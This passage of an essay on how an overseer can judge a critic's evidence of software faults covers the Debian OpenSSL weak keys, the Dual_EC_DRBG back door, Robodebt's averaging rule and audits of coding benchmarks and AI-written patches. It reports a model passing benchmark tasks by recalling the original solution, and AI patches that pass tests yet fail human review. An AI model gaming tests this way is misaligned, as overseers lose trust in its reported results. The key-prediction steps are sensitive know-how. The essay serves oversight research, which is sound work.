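| 500 | 124,750 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | over 99.9999% |

On average the first repeat comes after only about √(πN/2) ≈ 227 keys, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of keys. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. A test for repeats will almost always pass if it makes ten keys and almost certainly fail if it makes a thousand.

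A repeat is also very strong evidence, because a generator that starts from 128 unpredictable bits has less than a 1 in 10³² chance of producing any repeat among a thousand keys. People can argue about where to set the threshold for small slowdowns and timing leaks, but here the overseer only has to see that two keys are identical.

Some process numbers are more likely than others, which makes repeated keys more frequent. A reader's comment on Edge's article quotes advice from Metasploit, a project that publishes tools for breaking into computers, to try process numbers below 200 first when guessing a key made while a machine was starting up. If only 200 numbers were possible, all equally likely, the first repeat would come after about 18 keys.

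### Why a simple loop would have missed it

A tester who ran the key generator a thousand times in a loop would probably have found no repeats. Linux assigns process numbers in order and returns to the low ones only after reaching the limit, so each run would get a different process number and produce a different key. Generating all the keys within one process would not have exposed the defect either, because the generator's state changes after each key.

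When a reader suggested that tests might have caught the fault, Cox replied that the generator would have passed any single-process test he could imagine, and that he could not think of a plausible test that would have found the problem. Another reader later proposed making 100,000 keys and analysing them. This would work if each key came from a new process, because there are only 32,768 process numbers and some keys would have to repeat. At a tenth of a second per key, the test would take less than three hours.

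A tester who suspects the process number can check it with much less work by generating two keys and making the operating system report the same process number both times. The faulty version produces the same key twice, while a sound version produces two different keys because it also uses the operating system's randomness. The faulty version fails this check every time, although the check is not a failing test in the strict sense because it compares two runs. Metasploit generated all the possible keys of the common types in the same way, forcing each process number from 1 to 32,767 in turn.

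A critic who understood the patch in 2006 could have written the two-key check in an afternoon. The hard part was realising that the process ID was almost the only thing still changing, and a critic who realised that would have found the defect before writing the check.

### People who saw the repeats

Several people ran into duplicate keys before the announcement. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a system administrator at a marketing company recalls noticing in 2007 that over half of the company's virtual servers with the new Debian release had the same SSH key. He tried to reproduce the problem on test servers and failed.

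The announcement explained that each new server started from the same minimal system and ran the same installation script, so the key generator usually got the same process number and produced the same key. When he investigated, he looked around the system first or added debugging commands to the script. These started extra processes, which changed the process number and therefore the key. He had replaced the duplicate keys without reporting them.

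*How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (Palmer, 2024) recounts how the code-hosting site GitHub found in early May 2008 that some users could open other users' repositories. Palmer was called in because he had recently changed the site's login software. He and the GitHub team found two users who had the same key but said they did not know each other, and then another such pair. All of them used Debian or Ubuntu, which is based on Debian. The team had got no further when Debian's announcement came out.

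Weimer credits the discovery to Luciano Bello. According to a chat log quoted in the comments under Cox's article, Bello said he found the fault by accident because he needed a lot of prime numbers, which amounted to taking a large sample.

Once people knew the cause, one key was enough to show that a machine had been affected. Yilek and colleagues generated the full list of weak keys for each common key size. They combined 32,768 process numbers with three types of machine and three possible states of a file that OpenSSL uses, giving 294,912 keys per size. An attacker could produce such a list in hours or days and then look up the private key for any public key on it. Debian published a detector based on the same idea, but a key missing from the list may still be weak. In a message quoted in *bad debian openssl and -rand option* (emaxx-debian, 2008), the maintainer warned that one of OpenSSL's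 options could lead to predictable keys that the lists did not cover.

Yilek and colleagues found weak keys on 751 of about 52,000 web servers, and 30% of the servers that had them at the start of the survey still had them almost six months later. Böck (2024) reports in *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys* that hundreds of systems for signing email were still using the weak keys in early 2024.

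### A generator with a possible back door

A large enough sample exposes Debian's fault, but no sample would have exposed the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST included in a standard. Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, showed in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (2007) that whoever chose the generator's constants could have arranged to predict its output.

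The generator uses points on an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together and therefore multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the number from the two points. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If s is the generator's secret state and x(A) means the first coordinate of point A, each round goes like this:

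- compute r = x(sP)
- output x(rQ) without its top 16 bits
- replace s with x(rP)

Shumow and Ferguson observed that the standard did not explain where Q came from, and that some number e must exist for which P = eQ. Someone who knows e can predict the generator as follows:

1. Take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. The right one gives x(rQ), and from that the point rQ (except for its sign, which makes no difference).
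2. Multiply the point by e. Since e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, the first coordinate of the result is the generator's next state.
3. Use each candidate state to compute the next output, and keep the one that matches what the generator really produces.

The person who chooses the constants P and Q for Dual EC DRBG can pick Q and a secret number e first, then calculate P from them. Nobody else can feasibly find e from P and Q. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough for an attacker who knows e to compute all later output, including any secret keys made from it.

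Statistical tests do not help find the back door, because they look for patterns visible without e. The generator did have a small bias, which researchers had described in early 2006, but *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* treats this as a separate and less serious problem. A tester could have measured the bias accurately without learning anything about the back door.

A critic could demonstrate the attack on a copy of the generator with constants the critic chose, and an overseer could run the demonstration and see it predict the output. This would prove that the design allows a back door, but not that anyone knows e for the official constants. To prove that someone does, the critic would need e, and anyone who had it would probably want to keep it secret. Everyone else had to judge the generator by a short piece of algebra and the unexplained choice of Q. Project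 Bullrun recounts that in 2013, six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, news reports appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency had created the generator with a back door.

### Too many zeros

AMD disclosed a fault in 2025 that is easier to measure. Its processors have an instruction, RDSEED, that returns a random number from the hardware and sets a flag to indicate success. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68313* (2025), the 16-bit and 32-bit forms on Zen 5 processors returned zero "at a rate inconsistent with randomness" while still setting the flag. The 64-bit form worked properly.

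Zero is a valid random number, so no single zero is an error. A sound 16-bit generator returns it once in 65,536 draws, or about 15 times in a million. A sound 32-bit generator returns it once in 4.3 billion. A million 32-bit draws would contain two or more zeros about once in 37 million attempts, so a tester who saw two would have good reason to suspect the processor. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that the processor is sound, because the fault might appear only under conditions that the test did not create. Benadjila and Ebalard doubt that anyone can definitively prove the quality of random output in practice.

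The published description of the Linux fix contains no such counts. It refers readers to a bulletin in which AMD says it has determined that the two forms are affected. AMD has little reason to invent a fault in its own processor, so the maintainers had good grounds to accept its word without the counts that an outside critic would have needed.

Until it could correct the processors' internal code, AMD suggested that software could treat every zero as a failure and try again. Donenfeld (2025) questioned this advice in *x86/CPU/AMD*, a message to the Linux developers' mailing list. A test that counts zeros would pass if software discarded them, but the generator would be safe only if its other numbers were sound.

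## Programs that follow a wrong specification

Everyone agreed that Debian's keys should be unpredictable, but it was hard to observe the generator produce the same key twice. Other faults appear in a single ordinary run, on an input anyone could type, but the tester has no reliable statement of the right answer.

If a program departs from its written specification, a tester can take the expected value from the specification. A test like this would have saved a NASA spacecraft. But a program can also follow a wrong specification exactly, as in an Australian welfare scheme that demanded money from people who owed none.

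### The wrong unit in a navigation file

On 23 September 1999, the weather satellite Mars Climate Orbiter fired its engine to enter orbit around Mars and was never heard from again. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigators had aimed for it to pass 226 kilometres above the planet. Later calculations put its closest approach at 57 kilometres, below the lowest survivable altitude of about 80 kilometres.

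The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path. The interface specification for that file required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. Since one pound-force is 4.45 newtons, the navigators underestimated the impulse of every firing by that factor.

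A test based on the specification would have been simple. If a thruster pushes with a force of 10 newtons for 2 seconds, the file should contain 20. The program would always have written about 4.5. This is a failing test in the strict sense, and judging it requires no knowledge of orbits.

A test's expected value has to come from the specification. The program's thruster data were in English units, so a tester who worked out the answer by hand from the same data would have got the same answer as the program, 4.5, and the test would have passed. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) says that neither the programmers nor the testers properly used the specification.

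Software on board the spacecraft was another possible oracle. It made the same kind of calculation in the correct units and sent the resulting velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

Once the spacecraft was in flight, the fault was much harder to find. Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the file for four months. Within a week of starting to use it, they saw signs that it understated the thrusters' effect. But tracking from Earth could directly measure only motion along the line of sight, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The team found the wrong unit six days after losing the spacecraft.

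### A false debt from a correct calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving welfare. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was higher and the person did not provide evidence against it, the government demanded repayment.

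In 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, concluded that the method did not comply with the Social Security Act. Under the Act, a person's benefit depends on their actual income in each fortnight.

Here is a simplified version of the calculation, with invented benefit rates. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

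```
income   = annual_income / 26
entitled = 500 - 0.5 * (income - 100)     (at least 0, at most 500)
debt     = paid - entitled
```

A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and receives the full benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The program averages her annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the program calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

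Suppose a programmer tests this code with an annual income of A$26,000 and a payment of A$500. The specification says to divide the income by 26, so the programmer works out an expected debt of A$450, and the test passes. Any other test whose expected value comes from the same rule will also pass, and a reviewer who compares the code with the specification will find that they match.

Even a tester who knows the law can miss the fault by choosing a convenient example. This table compares the two rules for three people:

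| Person | Debt by averaging | Debt under the law |
|---|---|---|
| On benefit all year, earned A$1,000 every fortnight, reported nothing | A$11,700 | A$11,700 |
| On benefit for half the year, earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the other half | A$5,850 | A$0 |
| On benefit all year, earned A$2,600 in a single fortnight, reported nothing | A$0 | A$500 |

A recipient with steady earnings is the natural choice for a test because the sums are easy, but both rules give the same answer for that recipient. Social policy professor Peter Whiteford's analysis for the royal commission showed that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

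Changing the formula would not have fixed the program, which needed more information before it claimed a debt. A second woman might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, received the full benefit for the same 13 fortnights as the first, and reported none of her earnings. She would really owe A$5,850. Both women would have an annual income of A$26,000 and the same benefit payments, so no formula based on those figures alone could be right about both of them.

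That is roughly what the government had done before Robodebt. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the royal commission's overview, explains that a mismatch with tax records used to prompt a manual review. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. Robodebt instead left recipients to disprove the averaged figures, sometimes for earnings from five years before.

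Once people agree on the law, a failing test needs only one input. The test can give the program an annual income of A$26,000, thirteen full benefit payments and no payslips, and check that it does not calculate a debt. The test will fail every time because the program will calculate one.

Victoria Legal Aid brought a similar case on behalf of Deanna Amato, who had received benefits while studying. The agency averaged her income for the 2011/12 financial year, concluded that she had misreported her earnings from April to June 2012, and wrote to her at an old address. When she didn't reply, it raised a debt on the averaged figures alone and added a 10% penalty. The outcome of her case confirmed that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

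Replying did not always help. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the correct income for the year, but the system then averaged it and charged them. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Who gets to say what the right answer is

For several years, someone who submitted the half-year earner as a failing test would have struggled to get the expected value accepted. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the government would not change how it assessed income. In 2017, another of the department's lawyers advised, without citing any legislation or case law, that averaging was acceptable as a last resort.

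In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since concluded that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, did not advise that aspects of the averaging were unlawful until September 2019.

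If a critic had submitted the test in the summer of 2017, the department could have answered with an official report saying that the program was right. The test and the program's output would have been the same as in 2019, but the authorities accepted a different expected value in 2017.

People who had never seen the code could tell something was wrong. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister about the errors that averaging caused. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. Knowing the benefit rules and how irregularly many people on low incomes work was more useful here than being able to program.

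The same agency had another rule with a similar fault, called income apportionment. When payslips did not line up with the fortnights for which people reported their income, the agency used this rule to estimate how much they had earned in each fortnight. University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) explains that this credited people with earnings for days and fortnights they had not worked. The agency stopped using the method in 2020, and the Ombudsman found it unlawful in 2023.

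The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would make a wrong specification easier to catch. For example, it recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal requires a change in the law accompany the proposal to Cabinet, and that the government make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts. An expert who sees "divide by 26" can compare it with the law without reading any code.

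The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and that total redress came to about A$2.4 billion, most of it in cancelled and refunded debts.

### Permission checks that no document requires

A specification can also leave something out. Suppose a company asks an AI system to write a program for expense claims. The requirements say that employees can submit claims and look at them later. Each claim has its own web page, with an address that ends in the claim number. Ana notices that she can read Ben's claim by changing 1041 to 1042 in the address.

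A critic can easily write a test that logs in as Ana, requests Ben's claim and expects the program to refuse. The test fails every time because the program shows the claim, but whether this is a defect depends on the company's policy. If claims are private, the program is missing a permission check. If the company lets all employees see each other's expenses, the test is wrong. Without a written policy, someone has to ask the company.

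Sometimes the behavior is obviously wrong. Hardly anyone would defend a program that showed Ben's medical records to Ana. The rest of the program can also provide a clue. If eleven pages check who is asking and a twelfth does not, that suggests an oversight, but the twelfth page may be public on purpose.

### Failing tests that reject correct code

A wrong expected value can also make correct code fail. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from two OpenAI audits of tests used to measure AI systems' programming ability.

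In SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, an AI system gets a description of a problem in a real open-source project and has to change the code to solve it. The system doesn't see the tests used to judge its work, which come from the change that the project's own programmers made to solve the problem. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound. This set is called SWE-bench Verified.

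Many flaws survived the review. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company looked again at 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of cases:

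- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description did not mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for its model, and a faulty test can make a task difficult. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 have serious flaws. The true figure may be higher, since this audit did not cover the other 362.

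In one task, pylint, a tool for checking Python code, must produce diagrams that show the declared types of variables. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the project's programmers happened to write for their own solution. If another solution has no function of that name, the tests stop with an error before checking any diagrams, even if the diagrams are correct.

Another task involves SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three faults in one function, but the task describes only one. A system that correctly fixes only that fault will still fail the tests for the other two. These failures reveal real faults in the function, but they don't show that the system failed to do what it was asked.

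Passing a test that checks for unstated requirements can be as misleading as failing it. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software, so it could pass by reproducing what the original programmers had done.

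OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In another, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

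Some tests were too strict, and others enforced requirements that the instructions left out. Some instructions were misleading. Other tests covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, but the review with AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

An independent audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or had overly narrow tests. OpenAI's estimate was higher, but it also counted tests that were too weak.

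The people who wrote these tests knew the projects well and had no reason to mislead anyone. According to OpenAI, the problem is that they wrote the tests to check one particular change, but the benchmarks use those tests to judge every other possible solution. A critic writes its test with the code available, so the test is less likely to require a function name that the programmer did not choose. The test can still easily require behaviour that nobody asked for, as in the SymPy task.

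### When the critic chooses the expected result

If a critic chooses both the input and the expected result, a failing test proves only that the program did something the critic says it should not do. Even a critic that makes few mistakes can submit mostly bad tests. Suppose an honest critic writes 1,000 tests for a program with no defects and gets the expected value wrong in 1% of them. The 990 correct tests pass, and the critic submits the ten that fail, all of which are wrong. The better the code, the larger the share of failing tests that are the critic's own mistakes. The overseer can expose a false alarm from a noisy timing measurement by repeating the measurement, but these ten tests will fail every time.

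The overseer should therefore check whether the expected value comes from a source that the critic did not write. For Mars Climate Orbiter, the critic could cite a line in the interface specification. For the woman who worked half the year, it could cite the Social Security Act, though the overseer might need a lawyer to confirm what the Act requires. For the name `get_annotation`, it could not cite anything in the task description.

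Even without such a source, the test may be useful because it turns a claim about code into a question that other people can answer. The company that ordered the expenses program can decide whether Ana should see Ben's claim. An official who has never written a program can say whether someone who earned nothing while on benefit should have to repay A$5,850.

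## AI-written patches that pass the tests and are refused by maintainers

Once the authorities agreed on the law, one test was enough to show what Robodebt did wrong. But maintainers can reject code that does everything people agree it should do.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of patches (sets of changes) that AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review the patches. The maintainers would have refused about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

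### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. For each patch, the maintainers accepted it or asked for changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable.

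The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68% of them on this review, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest across the three projects.

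METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on a non-random sample of 31 such patches and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of 27 tasks. In this sample, failing the tests predicted the maintainers' decisions much better than passing them did. OpenAI's audit of harder tasks, however, found far more faulty tests.

The models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration (the automatic checks that normally run on each proposed change), and many of the issues were old. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier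 to pass.

The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and several generations have appeared since. METR found that benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but this is weak evidence of a widening gap. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if one counts only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

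### Refusals that a better test could explain

The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not solve the problem or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant it damaged something unrelated, and "code quality" covered faults such as verbosity and ignoring conventions.

The first two are usually faults in what the code does. If a patch breaks other code, some input now gives a wrong result, and a critic who finds that input can write a failing test. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals. The half of passing patches that were refused therefore includes some with defects a test could show.

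In a smaller study by METR (2025), its own staff, not maintainers, reviewed patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task was to make Hypothesis, a library that generates data for tests, accept type aliases, which are new names for existing types of data. Programmers can give Hypothesis their own rule for generating a certain type, but the model's patch ignored any rule given for an alias. The patch failed the two project tests that supplied such a rule. Without those two tests, it would have passed, and a reviewer would have had to notice the fault by reading the code. The reviewer could then have written the missing test in a few minutes.

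### Code that works but does not fit

Another patch from the same study had faults that no test of its behaviour could show. The task was to add a function to stdlib, a JavaScript library. The function extracts part of a string without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several codes. The model's version passed all the project's tests, and METR's reviewers considered it functionally identical to the human one.

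They still marked it down for code quality. The library already had a function for counting such characters, but the model had written its own code to do this. It had also added unnecessary checks on the type of each input. One of its other checks can never do anything:

```
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
	return '';
}
```

The length of a list is never negative, so `count` is always at least 1. No test can fail because of this check, but the next programmer to read the code has to work out why it is there.

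The reviewers thought this patch would take 15 minutes to fix. They examined four patches that had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge. They estimated that repairs would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours. The repair times are rough estimates by people who had not written the original code.

Automated tools can find some quality faults without running the code. Three of the four patches had problems with formatting or type annotations, which projects commonly check this way. The maintainers in the 2026 study did not have those tools, so a few of their objections may have been to faults the tools would normally catch.

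### What it means that maintainers refused a third of the human patches

The maintainers in METR's study refused about 15 of the 47 human patches, even though the projects had already accepted all of them. Standards may have changed, and the lack of automatic checks may have made reviewers more cautious. But the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed with the earlier reviewers mostly about minor improvements.

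When a maintainer refuses a patch for its quality, the refusal reflects both the patch and the maintainer, and the overseer cannot easily separate the two. The February test, by contrast, returns 29 for everyone who runs it. A second maintainer's opinion helps. If each maintainer refused 32% of acceptable patches and their verdicts were independent, two maintainers would both refuse only about 10%. In practice, both would refuse more than that, because people who work on the same project share habits.

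Dividing by 0.68 only roughly corrects for the disagreement on average. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should refuse. Suppose that a share q of a model's patches are acceptable, and that maintainers accept a share a of those and a share b of the rest. The overall acceptance rate is then

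m = aq + b(1 − q).

With m = 0.34, a = 0.68 and b = 0, q is 50%, as in METR's method. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten (b = 0.1), q drops to 41%.

### Does hard-to-change code cost more later?

A useless check wastes a minute of the next reader's time. Maintainability defects are serious only if such delays add up, and the best field evidence that they do comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025). It compared changes over time in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with those in 1,380 similar projects without Cursor.

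In the first month, the projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. After two months the gain had disappeared. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. The complexity score counts branches and loops, with a penalty for placing one inside another. Much of the increase came from having more code, but in a second model that tracked each project's growth, the estimated effect of Cursor was still a 9% rise in complexity.

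That second approach also found that projects slowed down after their code became more complex. Its coefficient implies that a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the following month by about 22%. This is a substantial drop, but far too small to cancel the initial gain, and He, Miller and colleagues suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, since a programmer who replaces eleven copies of a tax rate with one improves the code while removing lines. The data end in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer tools.

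*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracks the decline across 36 programming problems. Each problem grows over three to eight stages, and AI agents have to extend their own earlier code. In one case, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had written nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of moving the shared work into one function.

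To measure this, they give each function a weight,

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is one more than the number of decision points, such as branches and loops. They call the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10 "erosion". It rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of 473 human projects. The average was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects, although the projects were not solving the same problems.

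The average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, but erosion may not be the reason, because later stages also involve larger programs. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The cleaner code did not help the agent get later stages right, at least as measured by the share of stages in which it passed every test, which fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

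### If AI systems also maintain the code

In 2025, METR raised the possibility that human standards of readability matter less once AI systems do the maintenance, but called it "somewhat unlikely" because good structure seems useful to anyone working on a large project. An AI agent can read quickly, work cheaply and recall a great deal, so it may have no trouble with a 240-line function.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that coding agents' changes make later maintenance harder, in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three successive tasks from real Python projects and had AI agents do the later tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Across 1,996 comparisons, the agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points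 lower when they built on their own work.

Most of the harm came from earlier mistakes. The table shows how often an agent solved the new task with all tests from earlier tasks still passing:

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Comparisons | Success from human code | Success from own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

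The first row exaggerates the harm, because an agent that inherits a failure must also repair it, without being told to, to count as successful. The second row suggests that if an earlier agent's code passes the tests, the next agent can work with it as easily as with human code. The agents never saw these tests, so passing them was better evidence of sound code than passing tests they could have tailored their code to.

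Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that AI agents usually did worse when changing AI-written code than when changing human-written code. They deleted the bodies of certain functions from real projects and had an AI agent rewrite them until the existing tests passed. The agent then had to make a further change, either to its own version or to the human original. Across four models and four benchmarks, the agent did worse on AI-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It did better in three and equally well in one.

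Several things could explain the conflict. Patel and colleagues used older models. Their follow-up change built on functions the agent had just rewritten, while more than a quarter of the later tasks in the other study did not depend on the earlier ones. Some of what they measured was also faulty behaviour rather than poor structure. The clearest warning sign in the AI-written code was a changed response to invalid input, such as returning a default value where the human version raised an error. The existing tests did not cover these cases, but a better test could.

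So missing tests may hinder an AI maintainer more than ugly code does. But people still do most of the maintenance. AI agents do only about 17% of the maintenance on files they created, according to *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026). Neither of the two experiments had humans make the later changes. Readability also matters to oversight even if no human ever edits the code, because an expert the overseer asks to settle a dispute may have to read it.

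### Measuring maintainability with a program

A critic who cannot write a failing test for a maintainability defect could offer a measurement instead. Complexity scores are the easiest, since anyone can run the tool and get the same number. But a score can improve without the code getting better. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 19, and ten small functions, each with nine lines and a complexity of 2. The large function has a weight of 190 and the small ones total 60, so erosion is 76%. If someone splits the large function into two halves with a complexity of 10 each, erosion drops to zero, even if the split makes no sense and a reader has to jump between the halves.

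Complexity scores also miss the fault in the shop's billing program, because typing a tax rate in eleven places adds no branches. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, differences in the complexity and length of the rewritten functions did not predict whether the follow-up change would fail.

A critic can do better by writing a check for one particular fault, such as a check that fails if the tax rate appears more than once in the billing program's code. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) does this for 21 small C++ projects, checking both the structure and the behaviour of an AI system's changes. In 64 of 483 results (13.3%), the code behaved correctly but had the wrong structure. Such checks are repeatable, but somebody has to decide which structure is right, and METR's maintainers show how much experts can disagree about that.

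Counting how often people later change a file is no better. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* found that AI-written files get fewer and smaller changes than human-written ones. That could mean the AI-written files work well, developers avoid them because they are hard to understand, or nobody uses them. Results for one agent also may not apply to another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that AI agents differ more from one another than from humans on several measures of quality and maintenance.

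The most direct measure is how much harder the defect makes a follow-up change. A critic could tidy up the code, give both versions to the same AI agent with the same new task, and compare the results. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the critic would need roughly 1,570 attempts on each version to detect a difference of five percentage points (with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection). These could all be attempts at one task, but the result would then hold only for that task. For example, the eleven tax rates make it much harder to change the rate but have no effect on moving the shop's logo.

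## What kind of evidence each case would need

The seven cases described so far need very different evidence, from two identical keys to an experienced maintainer's opinion.

The table below lists, for each case, the weakest evidence that should convince someone who cannot read code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the rule behind this choice, which is to use the least complex mechanism that can check the kind of fault in question. Experts often need less evidence. Kyber's maintainers, for example, removed a division because of a private report. Evidence "runs by itself" if anyone can start it and see whether it passes.

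| Case | What hides it from a failing test | Weakest convincing evidence | Runs by itself? | What the person must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition (DynamoDB) | The tester does not choose the schedule | A harness that forces the bad order | Yes | That this order can occur in real use |
| Data race | The compiled program may be right in every order | A race detector's report | Yes | The detector, and that the language's rule matters for this code |
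| Speed and load (the lease manager) | Each single request gets a sensible response | A load test or model, or repeated timings | Yes, once someone sets a limit | The limit, the load and any model's assumptions |
| Timing leak (KyberSlash) | No single running time is wrong | A pair of runs that differ only in the secret, repeated to average out noise | Yes, on a suitable chip | The choice of inputs, and which data are secret |
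| Predictable keys (Debian) | Every key is valid | A large sample, each key from a new process, with a repeat in it | Yes | That the keys came from the real generator |
| Wrong specification (Robodebt) | The expected value comes from the same wrong rule | A requirement that the responsible people have agreed on | Only after they agree | That they decided correctly |
| Maintainability (the refused patches) | The program works today | A judgement of quality, preferably from two people who know the project | No | The reviewers' standards and honesty |

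### A missing harness, a missing oracle or no disputed behaviour

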